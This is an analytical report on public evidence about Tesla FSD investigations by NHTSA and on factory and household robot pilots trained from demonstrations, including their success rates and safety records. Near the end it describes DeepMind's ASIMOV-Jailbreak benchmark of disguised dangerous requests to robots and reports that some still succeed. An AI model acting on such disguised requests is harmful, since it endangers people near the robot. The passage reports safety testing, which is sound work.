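Crash rates measure how often a driving system fails. To find out why, investigators have to examine individual cases. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has open cases on Teslas that ran red lights, crashed in poor visibility or allegedly sped through school zones. A car that learned from human drivers could fail in these ways because it copied a bad habit, because the situation was rare in its training data, or because its cameras couldn't see the danger. If a driver was supervising, they also failed to correct the mistake in time.

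Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether there may be a safety defect. If it finds that the problem may be real and significant, it moves to an engineering analysis. The notice that opens a case mostly lists allegations. Readers can't work out a failure rate from it, since many owners never report a mistake that did no harm.

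### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened PE25012, its preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, on 7 October 2025. The notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The table shows the main types of incident, and some reports appear in more than one row.

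| Alleged failure | Reports that Tesla had to file | Owners' complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

All six of Tesla's red-light reports describe crashes, four of which injured someone. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. One owner's complaint, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345*, describes such a case in Florida. The car was first in line at a red light and waited about 45 seconds, then suddenly accelerated through it. There was no cross traffic. The owner wrote that FSD had performed well for 98% of the two-hour trip.

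This doesn't look like a habit copied from people. Drivers who run red lights usually enter the intersection just after the light turns red, and few wait 45 seconds and then drive through. The network may have misread the signal, or it may have reacted to something that often accompanies a green light, such as cars in the next lane moving off, which would be a case of causal confusion. Both explanations are guesses, because neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published a cause.

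Several failures happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suggest that the problem may be repeatable. The cause is probably something permanent, such as the position of the signals or an error in the map. Cars with the same network can all make the same mistake in the same place, whereas people who run red lights mostly do so independently. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem at Joppa, but doesn't say how. One software update can correct a mistake in every car, which is an advantage over retraining human drivers, but fixing one intersection doesn't show that the network can handle similar ones elsewhere.

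The driver remains legally responsible, so NHTSA is asking whether the car's sudden moves leave enough time to intervene. The answer probably depends on the type of failure. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared covers only 4 metres in the first two seconds, so an attentive driver could often stop it before it reached cross traffic. If a car moves into the path of an oncoming car and both are travelling at 40 mph, the gap between them shrinks by 36 metres every second.

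By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 mandatory reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for the causes, a timeline of each crash and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have prevented it. It also asked what the system does when its map and camera data conflict.

Tesla said in January that a keyword search had left it with 8,313 records to check by hand, most of them probably irrelevant, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer the questions about its own tests and about changes to the system. A Digital Trends timeline of federal action, published after mid-October, lists no later step in this investigation, which appears to be still open.

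### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in low visibility, PE24031, in October 2024, after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y using FSD killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of about 3.2 million cars.

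FSD relies on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added a system that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. At 60 mph, a driver who takes one and a half seconds to react travels 40 metres before touching the brake, so a last-moment warning is almost useless. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's records. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

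Tesla began work on a better detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after filing its federal report on it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated version, and is examining six more recent incidents.

The evidence so far suggests a camera problem, but rare data may also have contributed. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how many examples of fog, glare and dust each version of the detector had learned from. If there were few, adding more could help the system recognise these conditions and warn the driver. But if glare completely hides the car ahead, more demonstrations could at best teach the driving network to slow down, as careful people do. Seeing the car would take a better camera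 or another sensor. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but we can't tell from it what Tesla's engineers concluded.

NHTSA also wants to know why a 2024 update changed one visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. False alarms are one possible reason. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. It would give about ten false warnings for every real one. Drivers would soon learn to ignore a chime that was usually wrong, but they may miss a silent warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the evidence behind the change and for the detector's rates of false alarms and missed detections.

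It isn't clear how much this evidence reveals about imitation learning. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before most customers received version 12 of FSD, which replaced much of the hand-written driving code with a network trained on human driving. The warning system is also separate from the network that chooses the car's path.

### Habits that drivers may have taught the car

Speeding is the habit that driving systems are most likely to copy from people, because people do it often and on all kinds of road. Tesla supports its request to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in Europe with 708 driving samples from its engineering fleet, in which the car rarely outpaced nearby traffic. Tesla excluded cases below 25 km/h, which left 680 samples. In 12 of these, the car drove faster than the median vehicle nearby, but not faster than the fastest.

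Tesla's sampling weakens this result. Each sample had to include at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. If the only other vehicle was directly ahead, its speed was both the median and the maximum, and the Tesla couldn't have exceeded it for long without hitting it. The study excludes empty roads, and it doesn't report how often or by how much the car exceeds the speed limit.

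Tesla says the feature corrects for speed limits that the system has detected wrongly. However, the study compares the car's speed with the speed of traffic, not the posted limit, so it can't distinguish these corrections from real speeding. A speed that matches traffic may also be dangerous for pedestrians, since a car going 60 km/h where the limit is 50 needs 44% more distance to brake than one driving at the limit.

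Even here, the claim that the car learned to speed from people is an inference. Tesla decided to let the car's maximum speed exceed the detected speed limit, through a feature it calls "vision max speed". The network may have learned from drivers how fast to go within that maximum.

The evidence about school zones is weaker. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. The file covers about 1,000 cars and four incidents, none of them a crash. The petitioner's evidence includes three video links. NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026).

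If the allegations are true, the cars may have learned to speed past schools from drivers who do so. Or they may have failed to detect that the lower limit was in force, since it often applies only at certain hours or while a light flashes. Knowing what speed limit each car detected would help distinguish these explanations. In Tesla's European route tests, safety drivers had to take over in 3 of 652 school-zone encounters, but American school zones have different signs and rules.

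The best-known case of cars making incomplete stops came from a feature that engineers had programmed. In 2022, Tesla recalled cars to remove this "rolling stop" feature, which let them pass slowly through some intersections without stopping. The recall is therefore no evidence of what a network learns from drivers, even though incomplete stops seem like another copied habit.

Version 12 is a better test. InsideEVs reported that when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated it in 2023, he said it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and had learned from videos of people driving Teslas. According to Notebookcheck, he also said that barely 5% of drivers stop completely at stop signs, and a colleague corrected the figure to 0.5%.

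As reported, the corrected figure is the share of drivers who stop completely at every stop sign, not the share of stops that are complete. If every driver stopped completely nine times out of ten, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, would stop completely at 50 signs in a row. The figure could therefore come from recordings in which most stops are complete or from recordings in which hardly any are.

If most of the recorded stops were incomplete, Tesla would have needed to select the complete ones or give them more weight. The company filters its data in general. According to the Star-Telegram, former employees told Reuters that workers in Utah label traffic incidents as good or bad to train the system. But no public evidence shows what the version 12 network learned about stop signs before or after any filtering.

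Tesla's European tests also leave it unclear why the car fails at stop signs. The failure rate averaged 7%, but in the daytime results, which seem to be listed by route, it ranged from 1.4% to 11.9%. A general habit of rolling through stop signs would probably produce more even results, so the layout of particular intersections may be the cause. However, local driving habits also vary, and Tesla doesn't report whether the car rolled through, missed the sign or misjudged the traffic.

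A company can also deliberately train a car to copy a human habit. In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers who labelled video, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. Some said that Tesla had told them to ignore signs forbidding U-turns or turns on red. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*, one former worker thought the aim was to make the car drive like a person instead of a rule-following robot. If these accounts are accurate, some violations may come from Tesla's instructions to its staff rather than from unfiltered imitation. The accounts don't link the instructions to any particular crash.

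### Rare situations and inattentive drivers

Former Tesla labellers also told Reuters that FSD still had trouble stopping at railway crossings and for school buses. Most drives include neither, so a network may be trained on few examples of the correct response. Failures of this kind are the most likely to be fixed by more human data. In Li Auto's experiments, adding examples of a rare manoeuvre quickly reduced the error on it. But nobody has shown that rarity caused the failures the labellers described. Digital Trends describes a case in which a driver said that FSD didn't slow down for a crossing in fog while a train was passing, and swerved at the last moment. The unusual situation and the poor visibility could both have contributed.

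A crash in October 2026 has even more possible causes. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked by cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD active, but they had not confirmed that it was on. If it was, the network failed to respond to an uncommon scene, and the car's monitoring system failed to wake the driver or stop the car in time.

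Since 2024, Tesla has mainly used a cabin camera to check drivers' attention. Its owner's manual says this check doesn't work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who seemed to be asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia, with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. These cases show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often.

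Better imitation may make drivers less attentive, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes. If a new version makes half as many dangerous errors but the driver misses 10% of them instead of 5%, the number of crashes stays the same.

Tesla's publicity may add to the problem. In its July letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements or videos from Tesla and Musk and asked whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Musk answered a question about texting while using FSD with "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, he praised a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel. In separate correspondence, NHTSA said it was concerned that one FSD feature could encourage drowsy or impaired people to use the system, contrary to Tesla's manuals.

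### What outsiders can't check

NHTSA's strongest evidence concerns visibility warnings that came late or not at all, and even there the agency has not yet decided whether the cars have a defect. In the other cases, the public evidence shows what the car did but not what went wrong inside the system.

| Failure | Evidence so far | Records that would help to identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Running red lights | Six crash reports, plus complaints | The signal colour that the system detected, and its planned path |
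| Crashes in poor visibility | NHTSA's review of the crashes | Camera images, and the number of similar training examples |
| Exceeding the limit in traffic | Tesla's own speed study | Posted limit, detected limit and speed, including on empty roads |
| Speeding in school zones | A petition with videos | The limit that the car detected |

NHTSA has asked Tesla for most of the records about red lights and poor visibility, but it may not be able to publish them. In August 2025, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had asked to keep one entire reply confidential, so there is no public version. Land Line found that nearly all 55 documents on the visibility investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

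Sometimes the public can't find out which system was driving. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was on, but the headline leaves open whether it was FSD or the simpler Autopilot. It is also unclear which system was on in the three other fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson identified. Without knowing the system and its version, nobody can use these deaths as evidence about a network that learned from human drivers.

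Some crash reports may also be missing from the federal records or arrive late. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit because many Tesla reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

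## Robots trained on demonstrations at work in factories and homes

Robots that learned from demonstrations have a much shorter public record than Tesla's or Waymo's cars. The companies involved have published figures from two trials in car factories, at Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but they leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge the trials.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. DeepMind tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, an American maker of humanoid robots. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them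 on trays in the order each car needed, a job called kitting. DeepMind reports a 96% success rate and calls the trial a pilot.

The stock-market article *Mercedes-Benz Aktie* explains that kitting is hard to automate with conventional machines because the brackets lie in a jumble and each car needs a different set. A factory is a fairly easy environment for a learned policy, though, because the bins, trays and lighting stay much the same from day to day. The demonstrations don't have to cover hundreds of different rooms, as they might for a robot that works in home kitchens.

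Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes robots trained on a mix of real demonstrations and thousands of simulated attempts, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon model generated from camera recordings of a real scene. DeepMind also used 5,000 hours of manipulation data to give different robots a shared sense of touch. A separate reasoning model tracked the steps of the job. The 96% result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show what imitation contributed.

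The result is probably not zero-shot either. Verdict's *Apptronik opens robot training hub in Austin, Texas and debuts Apollo 2* reports that Apollo 2 robots collect training data at customers' sites, including Mercedes-Benz's, partly by teleoperation and partly on their own. The robots may therefore have trained on the same brackets in the same halls. Verdict also lists Google and Mercedes-Benz among Apptronik's investors, so all three companies have a financial interest in a good result.

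### What a 4% failure rate means over a shift

The number of failures in a shift depends on the robot's pace, which press accounts of the Mercedes-Benz trial don't give. Figure, another American robot maker, has published enough to calculate one for its robots at BMW. They loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. Over a ten-hour shift, that is 720 parts, and a 4% failure rate would mean

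720 × 0.04 ≈ 29 failures

or one every 21 minutes. BimmerLife (2024) reports a faster pace of up to 1,000 placements a day at BMW, which would give 40 failures.

This assumes the 96% applies to individual brackets. It could also be the share of whole trays the robot filled correctly. Suppose each tray holds ten brackets and the robot fills 72 trays a shift.

| What the 96% measures | Failed brackets per shift | Trays with at least one failure |
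|---|---|---|
| Each bracket | about 29 | about 24 of 72 |
| Each tray | at least 3 | about 3 of 72 |

In the first case, only 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, of the trays would be right. The robots can correct some of their own mistakes, and it is unclear whether a corrected mistake counts as a success. The precision of the success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If the robots got 96 out of 100 right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%, or from about 70 failures a shift to about 8.

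How much harm a failure does depends on whether anyone notices it. If the robot drops a bracket and signals for help, a person might need a minute to fix the problem, so 29 failures would take about half an hour. One person could then look after several robots. A wrong bracket that reaches the assembly line unnoticed could do far more harm. People who sort parts also make mistakes, and without their error rate we can't tell how much worse 96% is than their performance.

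*Mercedes-Benz Aktie* describes the rate as too low for series production. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The robot scaling experiments suggest that eliminating most of these failures could take much more data. At the rates in Xu and colleagues' simulated peg task, cutting failures from 4% to 1% would take about 7 times the data with the loosest fit and 1,400 times with the tightest. Brackets on a tray are probably closer to the loose fit, but a developer would have to measure how failures fall with more data to know.

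### Loading sheet metal at BMW

Figure's robots picked up sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and placed them on a fixture for conventional robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of its Figure 02 model, with more than 1,250 hours of running time, or about six months of ten-hour working days.

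The 30,000 cars and 90,000 parts are two counts of the same work, since each car needed three parts from the robot. The company's car total is better supported because BMW Group confirms it.

Figure set three targets:

- finish each cycle of three parts within 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
- load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift
- need no human intervention during a shift.

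It doesn't say how often the robots met any of them. The totals allow a rough check on speed. Loading 90,000 parts three at a time takes 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged one cycle every 150 seconds, well over the 84-second limit. This doesn't prove they were too slow, because the running time may include breaks, stoppages elsewhere on the line and slower work in the early months.

The accuracy target is also less strict than the target for interventions. A shift has 240 cycles at the average pace. A robot that loads correctly in 99% of them makes two or three mistakes a shift and has a 9% chance of making none. It would need a success rate of 99.96% per cycle to get through nine shifts in ten without a mistake, unless it could notice and correct its own errors.

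Figure logged the interventions, since it credits "every intervention logged" with shaping its next robot, but it doesn't give the count in its report. It also doesn't explain how it trained the policy, and mentions only "hand-eye coordination algorithms", precise footwork and tools for calibrating the robots. Even a perfect record at BMW would therefore be weak evidence about imitation learning.

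An earlier dispute shows why confirmation from the customer matters. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, until some time in March, a Figure robot had practised only outside production hours. A single robot then began doing the same limited job during production hours. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that the trial involved two robots in total.

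Figure has since returned to Spartanburg with a newer robot. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes a first demonstration of sequencing, in which the robot sorts parts for the assembly line, much as Apollo 2 does at Mercedes-Benz. Published error rates for this job would allow a direct comparison of the two robots.

The research group Epoch AI distinguishes a pilot, which is limited in place or scope, from production deployment, which requires proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality. On the published evidence, both factory projects are pilots. Figure's robots worked every day on a real production line, but the published data don't show that they were cheaper or more reliable than the people who normally load the parts.

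### Household chores

A robot at home has to cope with far more variety than one at a factory station, and it has no technician nearby to reset it. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists an Apollo robot's success rates in DeepMind's tests of the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, which give some idea of how much this matters.

| Task | Success rate |
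|---|---|
| Pick things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Task with a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Task with a dustpan | 32% |

The two light-bulb results fit the findings on precision, because the robot has to line up the thread to screw a bulb in but not to take it out.

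Infobae reports that the newer model's success rate is 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task. If these are relative gains, success on the ziplock task would rise from 40% to between 52% and 80%. The range can't apply to every task, because a 92% success rate can't rise by 30%. Parada told Ars Technica, as cited by UA.News, that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things. The 96% figure from Mercedes-Benz is therefore a poor guide to how the same robot would do in a kitchen.

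Failures at these chores also vary in severity, but a success rate counts them all equally. Dropping a light bulb, which leaves broken glass on the floor, is worse than the nuisance of failing to close a ziplock bag.

### Tests of harmful actions

Demonstrators generally try not to hurt anyone, so their recordings contain few harmful actions to copy. The recordings also contain few examples of what to do when a child reaches under the gripper, so the robot's response depends on how the network generalises.

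DeepMind has added a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts, to help it avoid hazards. Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. The starting rates would be more informative, but we can estimate their upper limits from the gains. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the robot had previously completed at most 70% of tasks near people safely if 43% is a relative increase (1 / 1.43), or at most 57% if it means percentage points. At least 30% of those earlier attempts were therefore unsafe or unfinished, though some of the unfinished ones may have posed no danger to anyone.

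The improvement came from an extra check on the robot's reasoning. As with Waymo's penalty for near misses, the developers did not rely on human examples alone to make the robot cautious.

Another DeepMind test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures whether someone can trick a robot into doing something dangerous by disguising the request. According to UA.News, it has 1,500 prompts. Press reports give different scores for it:

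| Source | With Gemini 4 Argon | With the earlier model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% |
| UA.News | 98.8% | 73.5% |

The two reports may be based on different parts of the test or different scoring methods. Both show a large improvement. If the scores apply to all 1,500 prompts, about 8 to 18 still got through.

Argon is a language model that supervises the robot's decisions, so this mainly tests whether the system recognises a bad instruction. A robot can also cause harm while following a good one, for example by hitting someone with a heavy bracket while moving it to the tray. A direct test of the movement policy would put a dummy in the robot's path, a situation absent from the demonstrations, and count how often the robot touches it with the supervising model on and off.

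General-purpose models have also had trouble with physical limits, such as how much force a particular robot may use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports results from an earlier DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in which every leading model tested broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together. Those models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best, so the figure may be much lower today.

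DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether several AI systems that control a robot together can detect that a command would have a harmful or uncertain outcome, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. *ARC* argues that such tests are necessary but can't certify a complete robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. The paper is promoting its own scheme for doing this, but the distinction is sound, because a model that passes every written test can still be controlling an arm with a worn joint.

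Testing the model alone would miss some hazards, such as delay. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so commands take time to reach the robot. If the delay were a fifth of a second, an arm moving at one metre per second would travel 20 centimetres before a new command arrived, unless a controller on the robot stopped it first.

An Apptronik executive told Verdict that the wheeled version of its Apollo robot fits current industrial safety standards, but recommended the two-legged version for its adaptability. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but it can make a legged robot fall over.

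### What a safety record would need

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" at BMW and names the forearm as the part that failed most. It gives no count of injuries, near misses or damaged parts. Even if nobody was hurt, 1,250 hours would be too short to show that the robots were safe, because the true injury rate could be as high as one every 420 hours, at 95% confidence.

If people doing the same job had three injuries per 200,000 hours, the robots would need to work about 200,000 hours without an injury to show that their rate was no higher. That is 160 times Figure's total, or a year's work for 80 robots on ten-hour weekday shifts. Less serious events, such as unplanned contact with a person, happen more often and could give an earlier indication, but a fall in these events may not mean an equal fall in injuries. In the Australian driving figures, harsh braking fell far more than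 collisions did.

Tesla's collision data at least give miles by road type, a definition of a collision and a rate for human drivers. To allow a similar comparison, a robot operator would have to publish:

| Quantity | What the operator would count |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours and cycles for each job, with separate totals for time when people were within reach |
| Harm | Injuries, contacts above a stated force, and damage to parts or equipment |
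| Human help | Stops, resets, corrections and periods of remote control |
| Task results | Attempts, successes and failures, including failures the robot corrected itself |
| Human baseline | The same events when people do the same job at the same station |
| Training | Software version, hours of demonstrations, and any simulation, practice or hand-written safety rules |

Human help needs a clear definition, for the same reason Tesla needs its five-second rule. If a worker presses the stop button just before the arm hits someone, a record of injuries alone would make the robot look safe. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions can save money, but withholding help when the robot needs it can make the work less safe.

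To judge a learned policy against a human baseline, an operator would also have to separate injuries the robot causes from injuries the worker avoids by no longer doing the job. A person who loads metal parts all day may strain their back, and a robot that takes over removes that risk however well or badly it learned to move.

Factories could produce better evidence than roads in one respect. Drivers choose when to switch on FSD, which makes its crash rate hard to compare with that of people driving themselves. A factory manager could randomly assign a person or a robot to each shift at the same station, with the same parts, lighting and line speed. Mistakes and stoppages are common enough that a few weeks of such shifts could show which does the job better, though injuries would take far longer to compare.
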